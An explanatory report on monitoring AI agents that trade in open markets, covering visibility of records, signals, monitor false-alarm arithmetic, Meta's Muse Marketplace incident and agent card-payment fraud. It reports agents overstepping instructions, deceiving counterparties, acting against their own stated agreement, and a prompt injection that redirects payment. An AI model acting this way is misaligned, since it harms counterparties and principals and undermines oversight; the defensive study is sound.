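# Safety monitoring of AI agents that buy, sell and bid in open markets

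## Who can watch an agent trade, and what they can see

An AI agent is a language model with tools that plans and takes actions without a person approving each step. In a market, those actions are searching, haggling, buying, selling, setting prices and bidding. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model plans again. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and the agent provider is the company that runs the agent for its users.

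Safety monitoring means reading records of agents' actions to catch misbehaviour, preferably before it costs anyone money. The monitor is whoever or whatever reads the records: a person, a program or another model.

Here, a market is open if strangers can enter it with an agent of their own choosing. Facebook Marketplace is open, unlike a company's internal purchasing system, where one firm runs every agent. A marketplace operator usually sets the rules of trade but does not control the agents that trade there, and some networks of agents have no operator at all. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by how much common governance the agents are under.

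### How much agents trade in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, according to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026). These agents buy products, send emails and make reservations. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item by itself when the price falls to a level the customer has set, and customers then have 24 hours to cancel, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*. Alibaba's assistant in China also places orders at a target price. Algorithmic pricing is already widespread among sellers, according to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition and consumer regulator. Firms are more careful about agents that deal with outsiders. In mid-2026,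 Reid and colleagues found that firms used such agents mostly for narrow, high-volume jobs such as answering customers' queries.

How much the agents buy is harder to measure. Over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, merchants on the shop platform Shopify took 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels as a year earlier, etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reported. But a person may still complete an order that begins in a chatbot, and the same article cites the analytics firm Quantum Metric, which found that automated shopping agents produced far fewer orders than human buyers. In China, where one app often handles everything from search to delivery, chatbot links led to roughly 5% of purchases on the video platform Douyin in October, according to The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*.

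Surveys differ widely on how many consumers would let an agent buy something on its own. The figure was 6% in PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* and 69% in a survey for the agency Croud, which ConsumerAffairs covered with some caution. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded and what people imagined the agent buying, since shoppers are much happier to delegate groceries than gifts.

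### Four kinds of misbehaviour

An agent can exceed its principal's instructions. Meta's Muse did this in September 2026, when it arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace without asking.

An agent can also deceive or defraud the counterparty, meaning the person, firm or agent on the other side of the trade. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents and stock drawn from real eBay listings. In one run, an agent instructed to exploit other traders listed a vacuum cleaner it did not own, then accepted a buyer's offer of $150.

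The agent itself can also be fooled. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a service listing with text written to look like marketplace policy, which led the buyer's agent to send the payment to an attacker.

Several agents can together cause a harm that none of them causes alone. If rival shops all leave pricing to agents, the agents may settle on high prices without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. The CMA warned in *Agentic AI and consumers* that interaction between agents could dampen competition in this way.

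A monitor needs different information to detect each of these. Only someone who has the agent's instructions can see that it overstepped them, and only someone who can check the goods or the stock can spot fraud. Evidence of manipulation is in what the agent read before it acted. Collective harm may not be visible in a single firm's records.

Agents can misbehave even when the people they act for mean no harm. Wang and colleagues gave five models control of 20 agents each, with ordinary instructions to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. All five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, without telling the agents to break any rules, the count rose to 107. The simulated platform deliberately did not reserve an item once its seller had accepted an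 offer. Proper stock control would make most of these double promises impossible, so the figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real shops.

### One purchase from request to delivery

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy headphones on Amazon for at most $80. How an agent carries out such a request came before an American appeals court in 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the company behind an AI web browser called Comet. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes the process. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon's servers communicate only with the shopper's browser, never with Perplexity's servers.

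The agent provider can therefore see the most. It receives the request, the $80 limit, the pages the agent read and each step the agent took. If it also runs the model, it can keep the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards a decision. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a 2024 paper for the research organisation GovAI, gives this as the reason for starting with providers, since they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Some providers may choose not to look at this data, to protect their users' privacy. Even a provider that looks at all of it can't see the seller's stockroom, what arrives in the parcel, or what agents from other providers are doing in the same market.

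As the marketplace operator, Amazon can see the customer's account, the pages viewed, the order, any messages sent through its site and, most usefully, every other deal the same seller has made there. It cannot see what the shopper asked for, so if the agent pays $120 for headphones, Amazon cannot tell whether the agent overspent or the shopper changed their mind. Amazon may not even know that an agent was involved, because Perplexity chose not to send the label (a "user-agent string") that would have identified its assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon had obtained an injunction to keep the assistant out, but the appeals court set it aside in August, ruling that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place in September, and the case continues in the lower court.

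The payment firms (the shopper's bank, the card network and the seller's payment processor) see an amount, a merchant, a time and a card. They typically do not see the conversation or the instructions, and often do not see the item either. A $79 payment to a familiar shop looks the same to them whether the agent bought the right headphones, the wrong ones or a different product. To narrow this gap, Chan proposed that the provider send the bank a unique identifier for the agent along with the payment.

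A consumer regulator ordinarily does not see a purchase while it is under way. It works from complaints, investigations and records obtained from firms, and leaves daily monitoring to the businesses themselves. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even when another company built the agent, and calls for regular checks of the agent's performance and of customers' complaints. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The regulator's advantage is that it can compare the records of competing firms, which the firms themselves mostly cannot or should not do.

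Sellers also have an incomplete view. Eight in ten merchants in the PYMNTS study expected to pay commission on sales made through agents, yet none could fully connect visits from AI services with completed purchases.

Visibility is not always divided this way. Inside Retail's *Qwen meets Taobao* points out that Alibaba owns the assistant, the catalogue, the payment system and the delivery network. One company could therefore, in principle, follow the headphones from the first question to delivery. At the other extreme are agents that people run on their own hardware or on rented servers. Chan noted that these have no provider in the middle, so monitoring falls to the user, and a user who means to cheat is unlikely to report it.

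### Signals

A signal is anything observable that is more likely when an agent misbehaves than when it does not. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring behaviour, such as prices and bids, from monitoring communication, which for language models includes the text an agent passes to its tools and the notes it writes to its own memory. Open markets need somewhat more detailed categories.

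| Signal | Examples | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and amounts | offers, orders, prices, payments | the agent provider; the operator and payment firms for their own part |
| Messages | texts to a counterparty, inputs to tools, notes to memory | the agent provider; the operator if the texts cross its site |
| Reasoning traces | the model's working before a decision | whoever runs the model |
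| Identity records | accounts, agent labels, signed authorisations | whoever issues or checks them |
| Patterns across agents | one item in two deals, prices that move together | the operator within one marketplace; a regulator across several |

The share of deals that go through is a nearly useless signal of a healthy market, though it is the most obvious one. When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit other traders, the share of the tested sellers' deals that the platform recorded as completed despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so an operator watching that rate would have noticed very little.

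An agent's messages may also not match its actions. In the experiments in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a trading agent received differently worded requests to take part in misconduct. When the wording stressed losses, agents agreed to the request but did not make the trades. When it stressed blame, they made the trades without explicitly agreeing. A monitor that read only the messages or only the trades would have missed one of these groups. Searching for incriminating words would not have helped either, because no agent named the misconduct in any of the 55 cases where it went along.

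Reading an agent's reasoning traces can sometimes reveal misconduct before the agent attempts it. In *BazaarBench*, when three of the models were instructed to exploit others, most of their attempts to overstate an item's condition or list something they did not own followed reasoning that had considered doing so. But traces can also produce false alarms and miss real attempts. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition in 72 cases and attempted it in two. In the market that ran entirely on GPT-5.5, agents attempted 150 double promises but considered making one in only 84 cases, so at least 66 attempts came with no warning in the trace. Plausibly, traces reveal plans better than carelessness, since an agent that has lost track of its stock has no plan to write down.

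Identity records show less than people tend to expect. A valid signature establishes which agent or account approved a payment, but not whether the payee is correct. In the manipulated purchase described in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, the signatures were valid and the audit trail looked normal because the right agent had signed a payment to the wrong payee.

Sometimes the only evidence of a problem is a pattern across deals or agents. One seller agent in *BazaarBench* had a single tablet and promised it to two buyers. Each negotiation looks reasonable on its own, and the fault is visible only when someone compares the two. The marketplace operator can do this if both negotiations took place in its own marketplace. If the second buyer is on a different site, only the provider of the seller's agent has both conversations.

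### Why most alerts are false

Any monitor misses some bad transactions and flags some innocent ones. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent transactions that it flags, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are right. The two are easy to confuse, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all transactions that involve misbehaviour.

Take 1,000,000 transactions of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. There are 1,000 bad transactions, so it raises 900 correct alerts. There are 999,000 innocent ones, so it raises 9,990 false alerts. Of 10,890 alerts in all, about 8% are right. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-positive rate *f*,

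precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

As misbehaviour becomes rarer the correct alerts dwindle while the false ones stay almost constant:

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

This problem arose in computer security long before AI agents. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the result to Axelsson, who worked it out for intrusion detection. It also cites measurements from a real security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly matched the activity they were meant to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Such cases are common in trade, where a sudden large order at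 an odd hour may be for a wedding.

The 1% in the worked example is optimistic for current AI monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether models could identify agents' decisions that the user should be told about, using sets of 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. Working from the raw records, GPT-5.6 Luna caught between 64% and 90% of the cases that warranted disclosure and wrongly flagged between 28% and 88% of the others, depending on the test set. Even with the pair of rates that has the fewest false alarms (64% and 28%), only about 0.2% of alerts would be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The false alarm rate in use might be a good deal lower, because the test cases that did not warrant disclosure may not resemble ordinary shopping, but it would have to be several hundred times lower for half the alerts to be right.

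Precision measured on a benchmark is no guide here. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the world but not in datasets built to study it. If half the cases are misuse, the monitor in the worked example has a precision of 99%.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts steps or whole purchases. A purchase may take an agent twenty steps, and a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps would flag about 18% of innocent purchases if its errors were independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster, which lowers the rate per purchase a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for the moment an agent gives in to a request to leak information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the detector flagged 59% of whole episodes at least once, compared with the 69%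 expected if errors were independent.

Two remedies follow from the formula. A firm can aim the monitor at transactions where trouble is more common, such as large payments to new sellers. If 50,000 such transactions contain half of the bad ones, the base rate among them is 1 in 100 and precision rises to 48%, but the monitor never checks the other half of the bad transactions. The firm can also pass every alert to a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 810 correct alerts and about 100 false ones remain, a precision of 89%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, for two language models that read the same record, because whatever fools one may well fool the other.

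### Stopping a trade and finding a fault afterwards

The harm from a false alert depends on whether it comes before or after the trade. In the worked example, a monitor that blocks trades would hold up 9,990 honest purchases to stop 900 bad ones, and some of the honest shoppers would lose the item. If the monitor only marks trades for later review, nobody is delayed, but somebody has to read 10,890 files, which takes about 900 hours at five minutes each.

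Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alert falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm, because some harms cannot be undone. Although a bank may be able to reverse a payment, nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has it. In the three simulated markets that Wang and colleagues ran under ordinary instructions, 353 double promises reached another trader, and 350 of those ran to completion. The operator needed to intervene before the second acceptance went out, and could have done so without a detector by reserving the item after the first.

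Companies have so far mostly given people time to check an agent's purchases. Target asks shoppers to confirm each purchase before payment. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation window allows a check after payment, but works only if the customer looks at the order. Chan suggested holding payments above a set amount until the user approves them, and thought real-time monitoring was most useful where the behaviour clearly breaks a rule and someone can quickly decide how to respond.

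Inspection by the buyer is another late check, and potentially a strong one. In *BazaarBench*, instructions to exploit others raised an agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings on the assumption that every buyer who inspected an item before confirming the deal would spot if it was missing or overstated and refuse it. Agents then earned $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under exploitative ones, so the gain almost vanished. Real buyers are less thorough, and buyers in the simulation who had goods shipped could not inspect them before confirming.

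A blocking monitor cannot stop some faults, because no single action reveals them. A price that is slightly too high looks ordinary on any given day, and only a long run of prices from several sellers could give grounds for suspicion. Chan's case for activity logs rests on harms like this, which people may recognise only long after the event, and only if someone kept the records.

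## An agent that arranged a sale without asking: Facebook Marketplace, September 2026

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026 as an experiment. One listing was for a Logitech keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. That night a buyer came to Robb's building to collect it, but Robb did not know he was coming.

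### The evening of the sale

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots that Robb posted. Muse, which was running the seller's side of the chat, told the buyer where to collect the keyboard. The buyer said he would try to come that night, and later confirmed a time between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The agreed price is less certain, because Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* puts it at $10, while Robb's own post mentions only a "lowball price".

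Robb found out from Muse, which messaged him after the buyer had gone. In the message, quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse reported the failed pickup, admitted that the automatic reply had made it worse, and suggested that such replies stop claiming Robb was at home. By then Muse had apologised to the buyer in Robb's name, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He and the buyer later cleared things up, and the buyer came back to buy something else.

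### What Robb had permitted

The first reports, including TechRadar's, said that Muse had acted without permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote more cautiously that Meta was still investigating and that Muse might have acted on an authorisation it already had. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reported that Meta first responded that Muse usually asks for permission.

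Three weeks later the Associated Press published a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb had granted an "always allow" permission when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. SMARTmania adds that Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and that the messages followed a template containing the address. Robb learned this when he went through the records with Meta's staff. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings.

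These accounts are compatible because Robb had authorised the messages but had not approved this deal. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. Muse therefore went beyond what Robb wanted, but probably not beyond what he had technically allowed.

Meta's current rules leave the same gap. Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), but the user can let it do other tasks without asking. Because a sale is not a purchase, a user who must approve buying a $10 keyboard may not have to approve selling one, even if a stranger will come to their door to collect it.

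Muse also made a second mistake, which the permission does not explain. It suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, the Los Angeles Times reported. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. This was the clearest misbehaviour in the case, but it got far less attention than the keyboard incident.

The press accounts do not include the exact wording of the prompt Robb accepted or whether he had set a minimum price for the keyboard. Without Meta's logs, it is also unclear whether the 9:27 reply was stored text or composed by the model, whether Meta's real-time check examined the messages, and why Muse did not alert Robb when the buyer began writing from outside.

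### Where the evidence is

Meta runs both Muse and Facebook Marketplace, so the agent provider is also the marketplace operator and has a record of almost everything that matters.

| Event | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Muse accepted a low offer | the chat, compared with Robb's instructions on price | Meta and Robb; the buyer has only the chat |
| The buyer got the home address | the chat, the reply template and the list of permissions | Meta and Robb; the buyer has only the chat |
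| Muse arranged an evening pickup | the chat, compared with Robb's calendar | Meta and Robb for the chat; Meta has the calendar only if Robb connected it |
| "Yep I'm here!" went out at 9:27 | the chat for the words, the activity log for what produced them | Meta; Robb and the buyer can see the words |
| Robb heard nothing until the buyer had left | the times of Muse's messages to Robb | Meta and Robb |
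| Muse offered another item $100 too low | the outgoing message, compared with the stored minimum | Meta and Robb |

None of these records shows where Robb was at 9:27. His phone might show it, but Muse had no way to verify that he was at home.

If Robb had used another company's agent, Meta would have had the chat but not his instructions or permissions. He has since been testing one such agent, Grok Bot from Elon Musk's X.

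### Checks that could have stopped it

Ordinary software can enforce some limits without understanding the conversation. The simplest is a price floor, where the software compares each offer with the seller's minimum and holds back anything lower. That would have prevented the $100 error, provided the software received the price as a number. A chat message may not include one, as in "I could do half." The provider can solve this by having the agent enter every price in a separate field, which the software then uses to write the message. A floor would have helped with the keyboard only if Robb had set one.

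The address also suits a fixed rule. The software already has it on file, so it can search every outgoing message for it and ask the user before sending it to a new buyer. The search would miss a description such as "the tower opposite the station" or a photograph of the front door. It would have caught the message to this buyer if, as SMARTmania reports, the address came from the template. If the approval request had also shown the price and the proposed time, Robb could have turned down the low offer and the pickup together.

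Telling from the conversation alone whether a pickup has been arranged takes judgement. The buyer first wrote that he would try to come and would message before setting out, which may or may not count as an appointment. A rule that looked for words like "tonight" would flag a lot of harmless chat. A model can read the whole exchange, but it may also raise many false alarms, as GPT-5.6 Luna's results in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* suggest.

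"Yep I'm here!" would pass every fixed rule above, because it contains no price, address or time. To catch it, a monitor has to notice that the message makes a claim about Robb's location that the agent's records don't support. A provider could have a second model check for such claims before each message goes out. If the reply was a stored text, as Muse's own explanation suggests, it would have been easier for someone to read the stored replies once before switching them on.

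The buyer's messages could also have triggered an alert to Robb's phone. They began at about 9:15, some twelve minutes before the false reply and 23 minutes before the buyer left. TechRadar reports that Robb was out, so he could not have handed over the keyboard, but he could have told the buyer the truth.

### How the provider monitors

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that agent providers monitor agents in real time and log their activity. Muse has real-time monitoring, activity logs and permission prompts.

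The wording of Meta's permission prompts matters a great deal. "Always allow Muse to message buyers?" sounds like a question about convenience. Many sellers would probably answer differently if asked "May Muse accept offers and give strangers your address?", even if the software treated the two permissions identically. According to SMARTmania, Robb said Meta had promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

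A separate agent called Sentinel reviews Muse's actions in real time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but apart from it, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel asks the user for permission "when needed". *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes further safeguards. Muse works in a sealed-off compartment, never sees the user's real passwords and cannot override Sentinel. A separate set of models and classifiers inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to take control of an agent. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

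This design is mainly a defence against attackers, and nobody attacked Robb's agent. Sentinel compares Muse's actions, and the information Muse sends out, with the permissions the user has granted. If Robb's "always allow" covered messages to buyers, Sentinel would let through a message containing his address. It may have worked as Meta intended that evening. Meta's two announcements contain no figures on how often Sentinel lets through something it should stop, or stops something harmless.

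Muse also keeps an activity log of everything it has done and plans to do, along with every permission the user has approved. If the pickup was in the plan, Robb might have found it there that afternoon, but he would have had to check the log himself. The records were more useful afterwards, when they revealed the "always allow" choice. Since the disagreement was about what Robb thought he was agreeing to, the log should include the exact text of each prompt the user saw.

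In another dispute, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those for private messages. A Meta spokesman replied that users must switch on two separate settings before this can happen, and Aten said he had not given the agent those permissions. A dated record of each permission should show who is right.

Staff or another model can review the transcripts of finished conversations. This is too late to affect those sales, but it can find faults that no user has reported, such as a stored reply that tells buyers all over the country that the seller is at home. Such reviews may become harder, because in September Meta announced a version of Muse's cloud computer that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Sentinel could presumably still check actions inside that computer, but Meta could not read the transcripts unless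 the user shared them.

### The costs of watching

A seller with ten listings might get eight enquiries about each and send four replies per enquiry. If every reply needs approval, the seller gets 320 prompts, and handling them takes about as much work as writing the replies. If Muse asks only before it gives a buyer the address, and one buyer per item gets that far, the seller gets ten prompts. Users who face hundreds of prompts will probably start to approve them unread, or choose "always allow" to stop them.

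*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same trade-off in an agent that Microsoft built. The agent is safer but less autonomous with human review than with standing access. Microsoft responded by moving control from the model to the software around it, and the price floor and the address rule work the same way.

Having staff read transcripts is expensive. If an agent provider handles a million sale conversations a day and its staff read 1% of them at three minutes each, the reading takes 500 hours a day, and any particular bad sale has a 99% chance of going unread. A model can read every conversation for much less money, but someone then has to deal with its false alarms.

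The monitor also has to read private messages, including those written by people other than the agent's user. The keyboard's buyer had no say in Robb's settings and could not reliably tell which messages came from software. Robb suggested labelling them "Sent By Muse". An agent with access to an inbox affects more people, because it reads messages from friends and relatives without their agreement, as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press. According to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), Muse's memory may also hold information about such people.

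Meta says that it does not link outside information about non-users to any Meta account, or store it in a way that would reasonably let the company identify them. It also says that it does not train its models on interactions containing users' private messages. A monitor could still read outgoing messages without breaking either commitment. A fixed rule is less intrusive, because a search for one address can run on the user's own cloud computer and keep only the result.

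### What British regulators obtained

Muse became available in Britain on 24 November 2026. The previous month, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said it had asked Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents, and it opened a six-week call for evidence. On 16 November four regulators, including the ICO and the CMA, wrote jointly to ministers. The regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess an agent whenever it changes, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

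On launch day the ICO announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme is meant to let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. The statement does not specify what Meta will report, how often, or whether any of it will be made public. Robb's case suggests some useful figures to ask for, such as how many users choose "always allow" and how often people complain that an agent gave out their address.

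The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after several weeks of talks, and that the CMA now needed to examine how Muse works in practice, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The two regulators also advised consumers to check which tasks an agent may carry out without approval.

Malcolm (2026), an ICO director, warned in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that transparency may fail if people do not learn the risks of the permissions they grant and the actions they authorise. This problem is similar to Robb's. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

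## Card payments made by shopping agents

Meta could reconstruct Robb's keyboard sale because it ran both the agent and the marketplace. A card payment usually involves a shop, its payment processor, a card network and the cardholder's bank, and they have a second or two to decide whether to approve it. They designed their checks for people who type in their own orders, and an agent gives them much less information.

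### How a payment gets its fraud score

When a shopper presses "pay", fraud software run by the shop or its payment processor usually scores the order first. The processor then sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank runs its own model before approving or declining the payment. Visa analyses 500 data elements in each of more than 200 billion transactions a year, according to its *Security and Trust*.

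Fraud detection software checks whether the customer has used this device before, and whether its location fits the billing and delivery addresses. It also looks at how the shopper moved through the site and entered text, since people rarely paste their own name. Purchase history shows what this customer normally spends and where. The speed of spending matters because thieves often test stolen cards with a burst of small orders. Stripe's *Checkout fraud* recommends fixed rules for known patterns of fraud and machine learning models for new ones.

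A simplified calculation shows how these clues combine. Suppose 1 in 200 orders at a shoe shop is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 199. An order arrives from an unfamiliar device, which is 5 times as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones. The device is far from the delivery address (8 times as common), and the shopper pasted text into every field (4 times as common). If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 5 × 8 × 4 = 160. The odds become 160 to 199, a 45% probability of fraud. Real models learn their weights from past orders, but they combine evidence roughly this way.

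The shop also needs a threshold above which it declines an order. If the shoes sell for $90 and cost the shop $60, an honest sale earns $30. A fraudulent one loses $80, because the shop loses the shoes and pays a $20 fee when the bank takes the payment back. If *p* is the probability of fraud, declining is better when 80*p* > 30(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 27%. The shop therefore declines this order. For a borderline score, it might ask the shopper for extra verification or have an employee look at the order.

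A shop often learns only weeks later whether it was right to accept an order. A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment can dispute it, often for up to about four months, and the bank may then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Fraud teams use chargebacks to label old orders and retrain their models, but the labels are incomplete because nobody finds out whether a declined order was legitimate.

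### What changes when an agent places the order

Michael Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, writes that when an agent orders for a consumer, the risk assessment can no longer use keystrokes, device identity or device location. The internet address may not help either. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to expect calls from OpenAI's own addresses, which don't show where the shopper is. In the shoe shop, the fraudulent order no longer shows any of the three signs of fraud, so its score falls from 45% to the starting 0.5% and the shop sends the shoes.

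A shop can just as easily make the opposite error and decline an honest agent's order. An honest agent may open thirty pages in a minute from a data centre and never move a mouse, just as an attacker's bot would. If the shop's model treats such traffic as 100 times as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones, the honest agent's order scores 33% and the shop declines it. So the shop can let in thieves if its model treats missing human signals as neutral, or turn away customers if it treats them as suspicious. The problem is milder for agents that work inside the shopper's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, because the device and location are familiar and only the behaviour looks odd.

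The third problem would remain even with better data, because a fraud score estimates only whether the cardholder authorised the payment. If an agent has permission to use the card but buys the wrong shoes, the payment is still authorised and a low score is correct.

### Riskified's 34%

Riskified, a company that sells fraud screening to online shops, tested Instant Checkout, a feature that let people order without leaving ChatGPT. It found that 34% of the data fraud models typically use was missing. The figure comes from its report *The benefits & risks of agentic AI in ecommerce*, which the payments news site The Paypers has summarised. Riskified also found that shops approved orders that a competent fraud system should have declined.

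The 34% is the share of inputs lost, and it doesn't show how much fraud gets through as a result. The loss might matter little if the remaining inputs carry the same information, but it might matter a great deal if device and location are missing. The figure also describes Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, moving payment into merchants' apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Merchants can again collect at least some of the missing data on their own websites.

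Riskified, which has an obvious interest in the problem, argues in *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* that merchants are left to pay for fraud they cannot see. It advises them to work with a company like itself, and in October 2026 it launched a product to identify the person behind an agent (Lagonsin, 2026, *Riskified launches AI agent identity checks for merchants*).

No one except companies that sell fraud products appears to have published a comparable figure, though buyers of those products share the concern. In a webinar that The Paypers hosted with Ravelin, another fraud-prevention firm, the online marketplace Kinguin warned that shops may lose location and device data if customers never visit their sites. Kinguin also said that shops had already stopped collecting some useful evidence around 2019 and 2020, when they cut fields from their checkout forms to make buying quicker.

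How much data goes missing also depends on what the agent's platform chooses to pass on. The signals listed in Google's *Risk signals* include the buyer's country and state and the browser, its language and its window size. According to an earlier version of the page, Google also passed on the device type and time zone. Knowing the state can help detect an order placed from a distant part of the country, but not one placed from another part of the buyer's town. Greenwood suggests that data about the agent, such as its identity, its conditions for buying and the sequence of its actions, could partly fill the gap, but existing fraud systems would need recalibrating first.

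### Proving which agent is calling

A shop can treat agents more leniently than bots if it can tell them apart. The usual label, the user-agent string, is plain text that any program can copy. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, because producing a valid one requires a secret key that the agent provider keeps. The provider also publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts of the request. The signature also covers the time and a one-off number, so the shop can reject a request that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

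Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vouches for the agents it has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and ties each one to a substitute card number that the bank and the network can recognise as an agent's.

These schemes identify the agent, but a thief can use a genuine agent. In one of Riskified's scenarios, a fraudster opens a new account with an AI company and enters a stolen card, and every later request carries a valid signature. Someone therefore has to check the person when they add the card, and the shop usually isn't involved in that step.

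Few agents identify themselves so far. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026. More than 65% of its customers had encountered agents at logins, registrations or checkouts. Arkose had to judge which of the unidentified sessions were legitimate, so the exact figure may be off. If it is roughly right, a shop that admitted only verified agents would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones. American Banker's opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* compares the situation to early online shopping, when the industry learned to accept card payments over the internet well before it learned to secure them, and fraud cost it billions.

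### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent provider may prefer not to identify its agent, because a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it. Amazon's terms have required agents to identify themselves since May 2025. They also limit agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), so a compliant agent could not use a customer's account to buy anything. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in its Comet browser, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

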